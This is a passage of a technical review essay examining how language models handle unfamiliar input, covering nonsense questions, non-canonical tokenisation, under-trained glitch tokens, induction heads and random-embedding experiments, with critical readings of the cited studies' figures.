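Zewe writes in MIT News that models in the study often answered correctly even when a question was complete nonsense. For example, a model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The table supports this for antonyms, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", but not for random words, where at most 24% of answers were correct. Zewe also writes that models often failed when the pattern changed but the meaning stayed the same. This was true of the smallest model, but the largest still answered correctly 84% of the time.

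The models could have got some answers right from the name in the question alone, because "Paris" makes "France" likely whatever the other words are. But the name can't explain all the correct answers, since accuracy fell to between 0.40 and 0.51 when the same names appeared in wording that belonged to another kind of fact. However, wording and pattern were the main clues in the training data to the kind of answer required. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to use these clues as a shortcut, but not how often they learn to do so from ordinary text.

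Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models without this special training. When OLMo 2 7B classified the sentiment of short texts, its accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms was 0.85 for familiar patterns and 0.48 for others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.69 and 0.36. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A model will usually do better on a slightly reworded prompt if it answered the original correctly, whatever caused its errors on other prompts, so the gap is weak evidence of a grammatical shortcut. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they do not know what it was trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

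The experiment with special training is still a reason not to treat global context as the safer guide. A model that translates invented words has to answer as though they made sense. If it does the same with "Where is Paris undefined?", it confidently answers a question that has no answer. Answering this way is correct only if the odd words stand for a meaningful sentence, and it may be impossible to tell that from the sentence alone.

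### Whether models agree about nonsense

If training constrains models less on unfamiliar input, different models should agree less about it. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured this agreement in the internal representations of 16 models with up to about 7 billion parameters. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors of its tokens in the model's second-to-last layer. They calculated the distance between these averages for every pair of 750 sentences. Agreement between two models is the rank correlation of their distances, which is 1 if both models order all pairs of sentences in the same way and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

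| Input | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Sentences with one content word replaced by an invented word | about 0.48 |
| Lists of real words | 0.38 |
| Sentences with invented content words | 0.34 |
| Lists of invented words | 0.31 |

Agreement was highest for natural sentences. Removing either the meaningful words or the sentence structure lowered it considerably, and removing both lowered it only slightly more. Among inputs with invented words, keeping the sentence structure raised agreement by only 0.03. On a separate set of sentences and lists written by people, the other three conditions differed even less from one another.

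Agreement of 0.31 on lists of invented words also shows that the models' responses to nonsense are partly related. Their vectors may reflect simple properties that survive the changes, such as the length of the input or the English-like spelling of the invented words.

This comparison is only indirect evidence about prediction. Half of the models are encoders, which read text in both directions and do not predict the next token. Two models can also represent sentences differently and still make similar predictions. A more direct measure would be to compare the next-token distributions of models that differ only in their random seeds, as Bau and Andreas did for their ceiling, using both natural sentences and sentences with invented words.

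## Ordinary text split into unfamiliar tokens

Invented words are new text that the tokeniser splits in its usual way. An experimenter can instead take an ordinary sentence and split it into a sequence of tokens that the tokeniser would never produce for it. The letters and their order stay the same, so the model should predict as usual unless it depends on the usual tokens, in which case it should fail.

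### How one word becomes one token

Most current models use a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large body of text into bytes, which for English means single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. To tokenise new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order.

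Suppose that it first learned to merge "a" and "t", then "c" and "at", then a space and "cat". With an underscore for the space, the word " cat" goes through four stages:

1. _ · c · a · t
2. _ · c · at
3. _ · cat
4. _cat

All four sequences consist of tokens from the vocabulary and represent the same text. The tokeniser always ends at stage 4, which is the word's canonical tokenisation, and the other three are non-canonical. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four possible tokenisations, the sentence has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, and the training data normally includes only one of them.

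In training, runs of very short tokens inside a word occur mostly in mistyped words, rare names and random strings, because the tokeniser lacks longer tokens for these.

### How much performance survives

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three post-trained models on 20 benchmarks, 11 multiple-choice and 9 with written answers. They split the questions either into single characters or at random, with every possible split of a canonical token equally likely. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

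| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models had no extra training on text split this way, so Qwen's results are surprisingly good. The weaker results are worse than they look, because guessing also earns points. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options each, splitting the text into single characters reduced OLMo's accuracy from 85.4% to 36.4%. OLMo kept 43% of its score but only 19% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The corresponding figures for Qwen are 96% and 95%.

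Zheng and colleagues also found that performance generally fell as they split the text more finely. Finer splits make the input longer, which could itself lower performance. To check this, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) used only non-canonical sequences within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so unfamiliar token boundaries lower performance even when the input is close to its usual length.

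Their main experiment covered 27 languages. Random splits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 23.8% on average, about twice the loss that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model on mostly English benchmarks. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces.

Within a model family, larger models usually cope better with text split into unfamiliar tokens. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), splitting text into single characters lowered Qwen2.5's score on ARC-Easy by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. But size doesn't guarantee robustness, since Mistral 7B lost 58.4 points and scored no better than guessing.

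It is less clear whether the type of answer matters. Zheng and colleagues found that performance dropped less on written answers than on multiple choice. They suggest that a model writes its answer in canonical tokens, so its most recent context soon becomes normal again. Ghosh and Jyothi mostly found larger drops on written answers, so this recovery cannot be the main factor in every case.

### When a different split helps

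Zheng and colleagues also designed four tasks in which a different split might make the input easier to use. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic with digits grouped in threes from the right, and on the other tasks with text split into single characters.

| Task | Canonical tokens | Different split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a string | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words for an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
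| Choosing a description of computer code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

Llama 3.1's tokeniser groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849 · 207 · 991 · 3. Grouping from the right gives 8 · 492 · 079 · 913, where the tokens represent billions, millions, thousands and units. Commas in written numbers also group digits from the right, so these tokens may have been more familiar to the model than single letters in the middle of a word.

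Splitting text into single characters does not always help, even with spelling. On CUTE, a benchmark for manipulating letters, words and sentences, this split lowered the same model's score from 68.0% to 52.7%.

### Base models answer in garbled spelling

The results above are for post-trained models, but Zheng and colleagues also compared successive training stages of OLMo 2 and of a model built on Llama 3.1. They gave each version open-ended instructions split into single characters and measured what share of the words in its answers were among the 10,000 most common in English. For the base models, that share was at most 0.317.

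Their answers were not random, however. One instruction came from someone who likes to host guests at home and wanted a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. A base model began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear" and later mentioned "gauests at your hoome". It could have copied "guests" and "home" from the instruction, but it also changed "my" to "your", as a reply should. This is a single example, but it suggests that the model used the content of the instruction.

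The post-trained versions answered fluently. Most of the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining, in which a model learns from example instructions and responses. Later stages, which train on preferences between responses and on tasks with checkable answers, added less.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) found a more gradual change when OLMo-2-7B had to complete short Python programs. Its success with re-split prompts rose during pretraining, then jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Success with canonical prompts followed the same pattern, so they conclude that robustness accompanies general ability and is not a separate skill. Their prompts ranged from lightly to heavily split, whereas Zheng and colleagues split every word into characters, which may be why the base models in Zheng's study did so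 much worse.

### Which part of fine-tuning matters

To find out what makes the difference, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter base model several times, changing one part of the procedure each time. They then tested each version on instructions split into single characters.

| Change to fine-tuning | Answers |
|---|---|
| None | Mostly normal words (0.786) |
| Also training on the instruction's own tokens | Still robust |
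| Plain labels, "Question:" and "Answer:", instead of chat markers | Still robust |
| No labels or markers | Garbled (0.070) |
| First part of the response in place of the instruction | Garbled (0.181) |

The model needs a boundary between instruction and response, but plain labels are enough. The last row shows that a boundary alone does not help if the text after it continues the text before it. The training examples all used canonical tokens, so the model had no practice with instructions split into unfamiliar ones. It apparently learned to treat the response as a separate turn and to write it fluently whatever comes before it.

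The evidence comes from one small model and one set of training examples. Removing the labels also makes it harder to tell where the instruction ends, especially if every token in it is unusual. That version may have failed partly because it continued the instruction.

### Do models treat odd tokens as misspellings?

Zheng and colleagues propose that base and post-trained models both recognise re-split words but treat them as misspelled. A base model has learned to continue documents, and a document full of misspellings usually continues with more of them. A post-trained model starts a new turn, where the misspellings need not continue. The explanation is plausible because runs of short tokens often come from typing errors in the training text.

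There is strong evidence that base models recognise words split into unfamiliar tokens. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat single words given as characters, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the post-trained version 92.0%.

Jain and colleagues confirmed this with whole Wikipedia passages. They gave OLMo-2-7B a re-split passage followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and told it that the two texts were identical. For the post-trained version, including the re-split passage lowered the average loss on the canonical copy from about 2.5 to 0.06, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 8% to 94%. The benefit grew throughout pretraining, so the ability to use re-split text does not originate in post-training.

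Yang and colleagues show how a model could do this. They gave post-trained models text split into single characters and compared the models' internal vectors with the embeddings of whole tokens. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% of the canonical tokens were among the closest matches at some position in the text. Accuracy fell when they removed the whole token's component from these vectors from an early layer onwards, but removing it in later layers made little difference. When they blocked attention between letters of the same word in early layers, the models recovered fewer whole tokens and answered less accurately.

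The amount of recovery does not explain the differences between model families. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% of the tokens on ARC-Easy and lost 2.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Within a family, recovery in the early layers predicted robustness better.

The evidence that models treat the words as misspelled is much weaker. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B a misspelled word in its canonical tokens, such as "farme", and the correct word split into single characters, then asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the post-trained model 55.8%, which they describe as random. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the post-trained model was probably slightly better than chance.

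A score near 50% could mean that the model treats both words as misspelled or that it is bad at the task. Testing pairs with both words in canonical tokens would distinguish these possibilities, but the published results include no such pairs.

A base model might also garble its answer without imitating misspellings. If it continues the prompt's pattern of single-letter tokens, it has to spell words in a way it was never trained on and may make mistakes. The output tokens would help distinguish the two explanations. Long runs of single letters would suggest that the model is imitating the token pattern, while the tokeniser's usual tokens for a string like "hoome" would suggest that it is imitating misspelled text.

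### Odd tokens as evidence about the document

If Zheng and colleagues are right, a base model uses odd tokens to infer what kind of document it is continuing. We can write this as an average over possible kinds of document, k:

p(w | context) = Σₖ p(k | context) · p(w | context, k)

Suppose one document in 10,000 is badly garbled, and an oddly split word is ten times as likely in a garbled document as in a normal one. If each odd word is independent evidence, the odds that the document is garbled are about 1 to 1,000 after one such word, 1 to 1 after four, and 100 to 1 after six. This would explain why the base model could repeat a single word correctly when the examples before it were normal, but produced garbled text after a whole instruction split into single characters.

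The base model uses many odd tokens to predict how the rest of the text will be written. Neither the local nor the global predictor describes this behaviour, since the global one discards the odd last token and the local one uses only that token. The experiment by Bau and Andreas could hardly have revealed this, because each of their contexts had only one odd token, at the end.

In these terms, post-training teaches a model that the instruction and the response can be different kinds of text, so it can use the instruction's meaning without copying how it is written.

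A single token boundary can be strong evidence about the next token. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model with 1 billion parameters the text "natural language processin". The model assigned the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. The tokeniser splits the unfinished word into "_process" and "in", but encodes "_processing" as a single token, so "g" does not follow this pair in the training text. The prediction is right for text that was tokenised as a whole, but wrong when a user has stopped typing in the middle of a word.

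Ending a prompt after a complete word can cause the same problem in Chinese, German and computer code, where one token may contain the end of one word or symbol and the start of the next. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the answer. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower when the supplied text ended inside a token than when it ended at a token boundary. Larger models did no better and often did worse.

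This is consistent with the finding that larger models cope better with re-split text. A model only has to interpret odd tokens that come early in the input, and larger models seem to be better at that. An odd boundary at the very end directly affects the prediction of the next token, and a larger model may have learned more precisely how the tokeniser normally splits text.

If token boundaries are informative only because models are trained on one tokenisation of each text, training on several should make models less sensitive to them. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning on varied tokenisations made GPT-2 XL more accurate on randomly split input. Ghosh and Jyothi found a smaller effect when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions and tested it on randomly split questions in many languages. Training on 30 copies of each question, most of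 them split differently, raised accuracy from 71.8% to 74.8%, but training on 30 identical copies with the canonical tokenisation raised it to 73.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the additional training, not the varied tokenisations.

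## Tokens the model was hardly trained on

Even when the tokeniser splits a text in its usual way, one of the resulting tokens may hardly ever have occurred in the training data. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) describes such under-trained tokens as vocabulary entries that receive too few updates during training. They are called glitch tokens when they cause visible errors, such as a model writing a different word from the one it was asked to repeat.

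An informed prediction after such a token has to come from the rest of the input.

### How a token can exist without training

Developers usually build the tokeniser before training the model, using a smaller collection of text than the training data. A string that is frequent in the smaller collection gets its own token. If the training data come from other sources, or a filter removes the documents that contain the string, the token stays in the vocabulary but rarely or never appears in training.

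A single document can be enough to create a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to their origins, which was possible because the model's tokeniser data are public. One file, which showed how long a Java variable name can be, produced several long tokens of run-together Latin. Another, a list of solutions to a word game, produced tokens for Swiss German dialects, such as "Ostschwizertütsch".

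Byte-pair encoding also creates tokens that serve mainly as steps towards longer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitromeFan", apparently a username, and the fragment " TheNitrome". The tokeniser merges the fragment into the longer token when the full name appears, so the model receives the fragment only when something other than "Fan" follows it, which may never happen in training.

Some tokens are very unlikely to occur in any text. Many vocabularies have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, although UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, never uses some of those bytes. Developers also reserve tokens for later use, such as marking the parts of a conversation.

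### What happens to the token's vectors

For each token, a model has an input vector, called its embedding, and an output vector, which it uses to score the token as a possible next token. Some models use the same vector for both.

If the two are separate, a training step gives an input vector a gradient only when its token is in the input. Otherwise the vector stays at its small initial value, unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, an unused vector e becomes, after T steps,

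e_T = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ · e₀

If the learning rate η is 0.0003 and the weight decay λ is 0.1, the embedding of a token that gets no gradient updates shrinks to 5% of its initial length after 100,000 steps and to about 0.01% after 300,000. Later layers then receive almost no information about which token was in the input.

Output vectors change at every step because every token in the vocabulary competes to be the next one. The score of token w is the product u(w) · h, where u(w) is its output vector and h is the vector that the last layer produces for the context. A step of plain gradient descent changes the output vector of every token w that did not come next by

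Δu(w) = −η · p(w) · h

The vector for the token that came next moves towards h instead. The vector for a token that never comes next only moves away from h, so over many contexts, the vectors for all such tokens move in a similar direction. The model learns to give these tokens very low scores, but it doesn't learn to distinguish them from one another.

### Finding them from the weights

In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published blog posts about strings that GPT models could not repeat. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo automated the search for such tokens. If a model's input and output vectors are separate, their method ranks tokens by the length of their input vectors, shortest first. If the vectors are shared, it ranks tokens by how similar in direction their vectors are to those of tokens known to be unused.

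They then tested the top 2% of each ranking with three prompts that make a model almost certain to repeat a normal token. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives about twenty examples with the token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in all three prompts.

Because OLMo v1.7's training data are public, Land and Bartolo could compare their rankings with how often each token occurred in training. The rankings agreed closely with those counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also applied the repetition test to the whole vocabulary. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were in the top 2% of the ranking.

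| Model | Tokeniser | Confirmed under-trained | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 | 0.20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from OpenAI's | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from OpenAI's | 2,450 | 1.6% |

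The first five rows support the explanation that under-trained tokens come from a mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's. GPT-NeoX and its tokeniser were trained on the same collection, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo uses that tokeniser with other training data and has 178 failures. GPT-J and Phi-2 reuse GPT-2's tokeniser and have more failures than GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed under-trained token in both GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

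The count for Qwen1.5 is probably too low. Of the 2,966 tokens that Land and Bartolo tested, 83% failed, so there may well be others below the cut-off. Model size can matter too. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B has 800, although their vocabularies are the same size. But the larger versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 had slightly more failures than the smaller ones.

The test measures whether a model can produce a token, not whether it can read one. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a token that marks the start of a text. The token's vectors show that it was present in training, but the model never gave it a probability above about 10⁻⁸ in the test, because it occurs only at the beginning of a text and so is never the correct next token.

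### Why newer counts are so much higher

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a much broader definition in *GlitchPatch*. They asked post-trained models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and called an entry a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They flagged 22,026 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, or 17.17% of the vocabulary, and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, or 11.86%. The Llama count is about 40 times the number that Land and Bartolo confirmed for Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size.

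Spelling and counting are difficult even with well-trained tokens, because the model receives a whole word or fragment as one token and has no direct access to its letters. A model may always use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues therefore recalculated their results with narrower definitions.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
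|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |

Across all ten models tested, 45% of the flagged tokens passed the repetition task. Tang and colleagues argue that the length failures are mostly specific to certain tokens, since models correctly count the characters in at least 80% of their vocabulary. But a token can be difficult for reasons other than a lack of training. For instance, the characters in long tokens are harder to count than those in short ones.

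The two Llama models also suggest that the tests partly measure a model's ability. The smaller model has about 6,000 more flagged tokens, although the two share a tokeniser and the same tokens would have been rare for both if their training data were similar.

The repetition task alone flags 21 times as many tokens in Llama-3.1-8B as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. Land and Bartolo give the model many examples to copy and count a probability of 1% as a success. Tang and colleagues give a single instruction and require the model's answer to match the string exactly. A token that the model produces with a probability of 20% would pass the first test but could easily fail the second. The higher counts therefore do not show that under-trained tokens have become more common.

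### Replacing the token but not the text

Tang and colleagues mainly set out to repair glitch tokens without changing the model. Their method replaces a flagged token with a sequence of other tokens that represents the same text. For the fragment "rastructure", this might be "ra" followed by "structure". Every replacement token must have passed all three tasks.

For each flagged token, a program ranks the possible sequences and tries up to eight of them in a set of test prompts. It keeps the best one if the improvement is large enough and it also passes a separate set of prompts. The final evaluation uses the original three tasks, which are worded differently from all the earlier prompts.

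The replacements fixed an average of 85.10% of flagged tokens across the ten models, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%. Each replacement changes only which tokens represent the string, keeping the characters and the surrounding text the same. This would not help if the model failed because the string itself was strange, so for most flagged tokens the failure must depend on the string being represented as a single token.

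This does not prove that a lack of training caused the problem with that representation. Splitting a token also exposes more of its letters, which could make spelling and counting easier for any word. But under the narrower definition, which covers only tokens that failed the repetition task, the replacements still fixed an average of 82.2%. Repeating a string does not require the model to identify its letters, so better access to them is unlikely to explain most of that result.

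The program's success is unlikely to come simply from trying many sequences until one happened to work, since in Qwen3.8-27B it fixed 85.4% of the tokens that had only one to three possible replacements. The choice of pieces still matters a great deal. Undoing the last merge, which sometimes leaves another flagged token in the sequence, fixed only 42% of Qwen's flagged tokens. Splitting them into single bytes fixed 51%, even with no limit on the number of pieces. The single-byte result fits the earlier finding that models cope less well with single characters than with random splits.

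Tang and colleagues also tried deleting the merge rules for the flagged tokens from the tokeniser. This fixed 36.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's flagged tokens, but 9.7% of its normal tokens began to fail. Without the rule for "rastructure", for example, Qwen's tokeniser splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the word fails the tests. A familiar word can therefore fail because it is split in an unfamiliar way, which is further evidence that these tests detect more than under-training.

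The input vector of a flagged token can still carry some information. Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fortawesome", a flagged token that names an icon library, and the model described a game about building forts. When they put a space between "fort" and "awesome", it described the icon library. The first answer was wrong but related to forts, so the model had apparently learned part of what the token's spelling suggests.

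### Whether the damage spreads to the rest of the text

The repair experiment also measures how a flagged token affects later predictions. For each model, Tang and colleagues sampled 1,000 flagged tokens and had another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, write a passage of about 200 tokens around each token's string. They measured the total loss on the 32 tokens after the string, before and after the replacement. These tokens are the same in both versions, so the losses can be compared directly.

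The loss fell by an average of 3.8%, counting tokens without a replacement as unchanged. Among repaired tokens, it fell by 4.4%.

The total loss over 32 tokens doesn't show where the change occurs, so it isn't enough to conclude that the surrounding context makes up for the damaged token. Suppose the average loss is 2 per token, so that the total is 64 and a 4.4% reduction is about 2.8. If the reduction is spread evenly, each of the 32 correct tokens becomes about 9% more probable. If it all falls on the first token, that token becomes about 17 times as probable, which would mean that the damaged token had badly distorted the prediction directly after it.

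The 4.4% figure also lacks a comparison with ordinary tokens. Most single words have little effect on the total loss over the next 32 tokens, so 4.4% might be most of a normal token's contribution. The sample includes many tokens that the model can repeat perfectly well, and these probably reduce the average effect. The result is consistent with a prediction that relies mainly on context, but a much larger effect on the next token is equally possible.

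A different test gives clearer evidence that the damage is limited to the flagged token itself. Tang and colleagues wrote sentences that contained a flagged token and asked three models questions that could be answered from the other words alone. They wanted to check that replacing the token did no harm, but the test also shows how much harm the original token did. The models answered 89.4% of the questions correctly with the original token and 89.3% with the replacement, so the flagged token had no measurable effect on their use of the words around it.

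In five models, the replacements raised average accuracy from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about things whose names contained a flagged token. Accuracy at copying a whole sentence exactly rose from 39.5% to 65.7%.

Neither test measures the full next-token distribution. One could cut each passage directly after the flagged token and compare the model's prediction with the global predictor's, with the unigram distribution, and with the model's own prediction after the replacement. If the token's representation is nearly empty, the model's prediction should be close to the global predictor's.

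### Familiar tokens in an unfamiliar pair

Two tokens can each be well trained even if one never directly followed the other in the training data. Tang and colleagues' ranking allows for this by using failure rates for adjacent pairs as well as single tokens. When they left out the pair failure rates, the share of flagged tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5% to 81.7%. All the replacement tokens had passed the three tasks individually, so some must work less well in combination.

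Tokens that contain incomplete characters could produce more extreme cases. In UTF-8, a Greek or Arabic letter takes two bytes, and a token may end after the first byte or begin with the second. If one token ends with the first byte of a Greek letter and the next begins with the second byte of an Arabic letter, the two bytes can form a valid character. Both tokens may be common in their own languages, but they would almost never appear side by side in ordinary text.

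This resembles the surprising contexts of Bau and Andreas. But the usual continuations of "ate" still make sense after "the pizza ate", whereas half a character has no meaning until it is joined to the other half. The local predictor would therefore continue a letter that is not in the text.

### Reports from current commercial models

Outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of closed models, so they have to test candidate strings through prompts. Land and Bartolo asked models to copy a list of supposed passwords. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many strings that were under-trained in open models with the same tokeniser. The OpenAI models replaced a string with something else and then could not distinguish the two, or repeated themselves endlessly. Claude 2.1 failed on some candidates, but none of the strings caused failures in the Claude 3 models.

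Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in newer systems (GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5), but they cite only posts by users. The GPT-6 source is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless loop of repeated tokens. Such a loop can have other causes, so it is not in itself evidence of an under-trained token.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the post about Claude, reports that the model was sent only the words "see the below" and a dash, and responded with text that looked like the rest of the user's message, such as a story or a transcript. Some readers could reproduce this and others could not. A second user account, *What Claude Saw Below*, also describes the prompt as an unfinished thought. The words are all common, so a likelier explanation than undertrained tokens is that the model continued the user's turn, as a base model would, instead of starting its own.

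In the 2025 post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Lennart Finke argues from the token embeddings of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites. One reader objected that the length of an embedding depends on several factors besides how often the token occurred, and that the argument assumes a particular use of weight decay.

gpt-oss plausibly has a mismatch between its tokeniser and its training data. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the tokeniser extends the one used for GPT-4o, while the training data were text only, focused on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered for harmful content. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) used the output vectors of gpt-oss-120b to look for glitch tokens without running the model. The method found a Chinese token, meaning roughly "plant encyclopaedia",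 that users had already reported as a glitch token. This one case shows that the method can find glitch tokens, but not how many it would miss or how many normal tokens it would flag.

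## New symbols whose pattern must be read from the context

An under-trained token usually appears in ordinary text, so a model can still use the words around it. When the input is a string of arbitrary symbols, the model can't draw on its training in this way, because the training text contains no information about which symbol follows which. It may still be able to predict the next symbol through in-context learning if the input contains examples of the pattern.

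### Induction heads

Suppose that a sequence contains token A followed by B, and that A appears again later. If the sequence tends to repeat itself, B is a good guess for the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how transformers make this guess. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions according to separate learned rules. Two heads in different layers work together:

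1. At every position, a previous-token head adds information about the token just before it. The vector for B now indicates that A came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second A, an induction head searches for earlier positions whose preceding token was A, and finds B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity into the vector at the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

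The search depends on information that the previous-token head has already moved, so transformers with only one layer do not form induction heads.

To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues used a sequence of completely random tokens followed by the same sequence again. They used random tokens because in ordinary text a head might seem to copy when it is attending to words that would fit the sentence anyway. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, no model can have an average loss below ln 50,000, or about 10.8, on the first copy. On the second copy, a perfect induction head could bring the loss close to zero after the first token or two.

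An induction head uses the last token, A, to find the relevant place in the input. The local predictor also uses A, but to predict whatever usually follows it in the training text. The global predictor does not use A, so it could not find that place.

The same mechanism works whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues therefore say that it can in some sense work out of distribution, as long as what followed a token early in the input is a good guide to what follows it later. They also suggest that some heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such a head could help translate a sentence word by word, by finding the foreign word that corresponds to the next word of the translation.

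"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In language models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens and then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same period. For small models without feedforward layers, disabling individual heads gave strong evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational.

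### Tokens with random embeddings

The repeated-sequence test puts familiar tokens in a new order. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) made the tokens unfamiliar too, by giving them random embeddings. A random embedding carries no information about a word's meaning or grammar, but a model can still detect when the same one occurs twice. Anand and colleagues define structural in-context learning as the ability to do a task regardless of what the embeddings contain.

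One test used sentences of the form "The dog is happy". Researchers trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using a model's internal vectors for words in ordinary text. They then applied it to sentences in which random embeddings replaced both the noun and the adjective. The rest of the sentence shows which word is the noun, so the classifier should still work if the model uses that context. The models were versions of BERT, which fills in blanks using the text on both sides and does not predict the next token.

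Accuracy on the random embeddings rose early in training, then fell to chance. The models came to infer a word's part of speech from the word itself instead of its position. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", their vectors for "happy" resembled those of nouns early in training and those of adjectives later.

Anand and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in Pythia-1.4B, which does predict the next token. They used a syllogism:

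All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …

The correct continuation is Z, and its probability was compared with that of Y. When X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When X had a random embedding, accuracy rose briefly and then fell below chance.

A score below chance means the model consistently favoured Y. An induction head would also favour Y, because Y followed "All X are" in the first sentence. The model may therefore have kept the ability to copy after an unfamiliar token and lost only the further step that leads to Z. A test in which copying gives the right answer would show whether this is so.

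### The noun-and-adjective task

To control how often each word occurs, Anand and colleagues also trained small BERT-style models on an artificial task. Each input contains a three-word sentence, a query word from that sentence and three blanks for the answer. If the query is the noun, the answer is the adjective followed by the noun twice, so "dog is happy" with the query "dog" gives "happy dog dog". If the query is the adjective, the answer is the adjective three times.

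An adjective always comes directly after "is", so the context always shows whether a word is a noun or an adjective. The word's position alone is not enough, because some sentences have the order "is happy dog". In the main experiments, 10% of the words could serve as either noun or adjective, so a model that only memorised each word's class would be right at most 95% of the time. No in-context solution emerged when there were no ambiguous words.

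Word frequencies were skewed, as in real language. In the most skewed version, the most common word occurred about 30,000 times as often as the 1,000th most common. After ordinary training, accuracy was near zero for the rarest words, although overall accuracy was high because these words hardly ever came up. Accuracy on words with random embeddings peaked early, then fell to zero. The fall began when the embeddings alone started to distinguish nouns from adjectives.

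By the end of training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives had formed two clusters far from their random starting values, so a new random embedding was unlike anything the later layers normally received. Increasing weight decay tenfold made little or no difference.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarises a proposed explanation for why in-context learning fades even for familiar tokens. On this account, using the context is at first more accurate for rare classes than using memorised knowledge. As the model trains on more examples of a class, its memorised knowledge of that class becomes more accurate, and the model relies on it instead. This fits the BERT results, where context stopped improving the classification of common words sooner than that of rare ones.

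### Resetting the embeddings

Anand and colleagues prevented the loss with active forgetting, a method that had helped models adapt to new languages. It resets the whole embedding table to new random values at regular intervals, here every 1,000 training steps. The model therefore regularly trains on random embeddings, and its later layers cannot rely on a word's embedding to identify its class. With these resets, accuracy on unseen words became nearly perfect at every level of skew.

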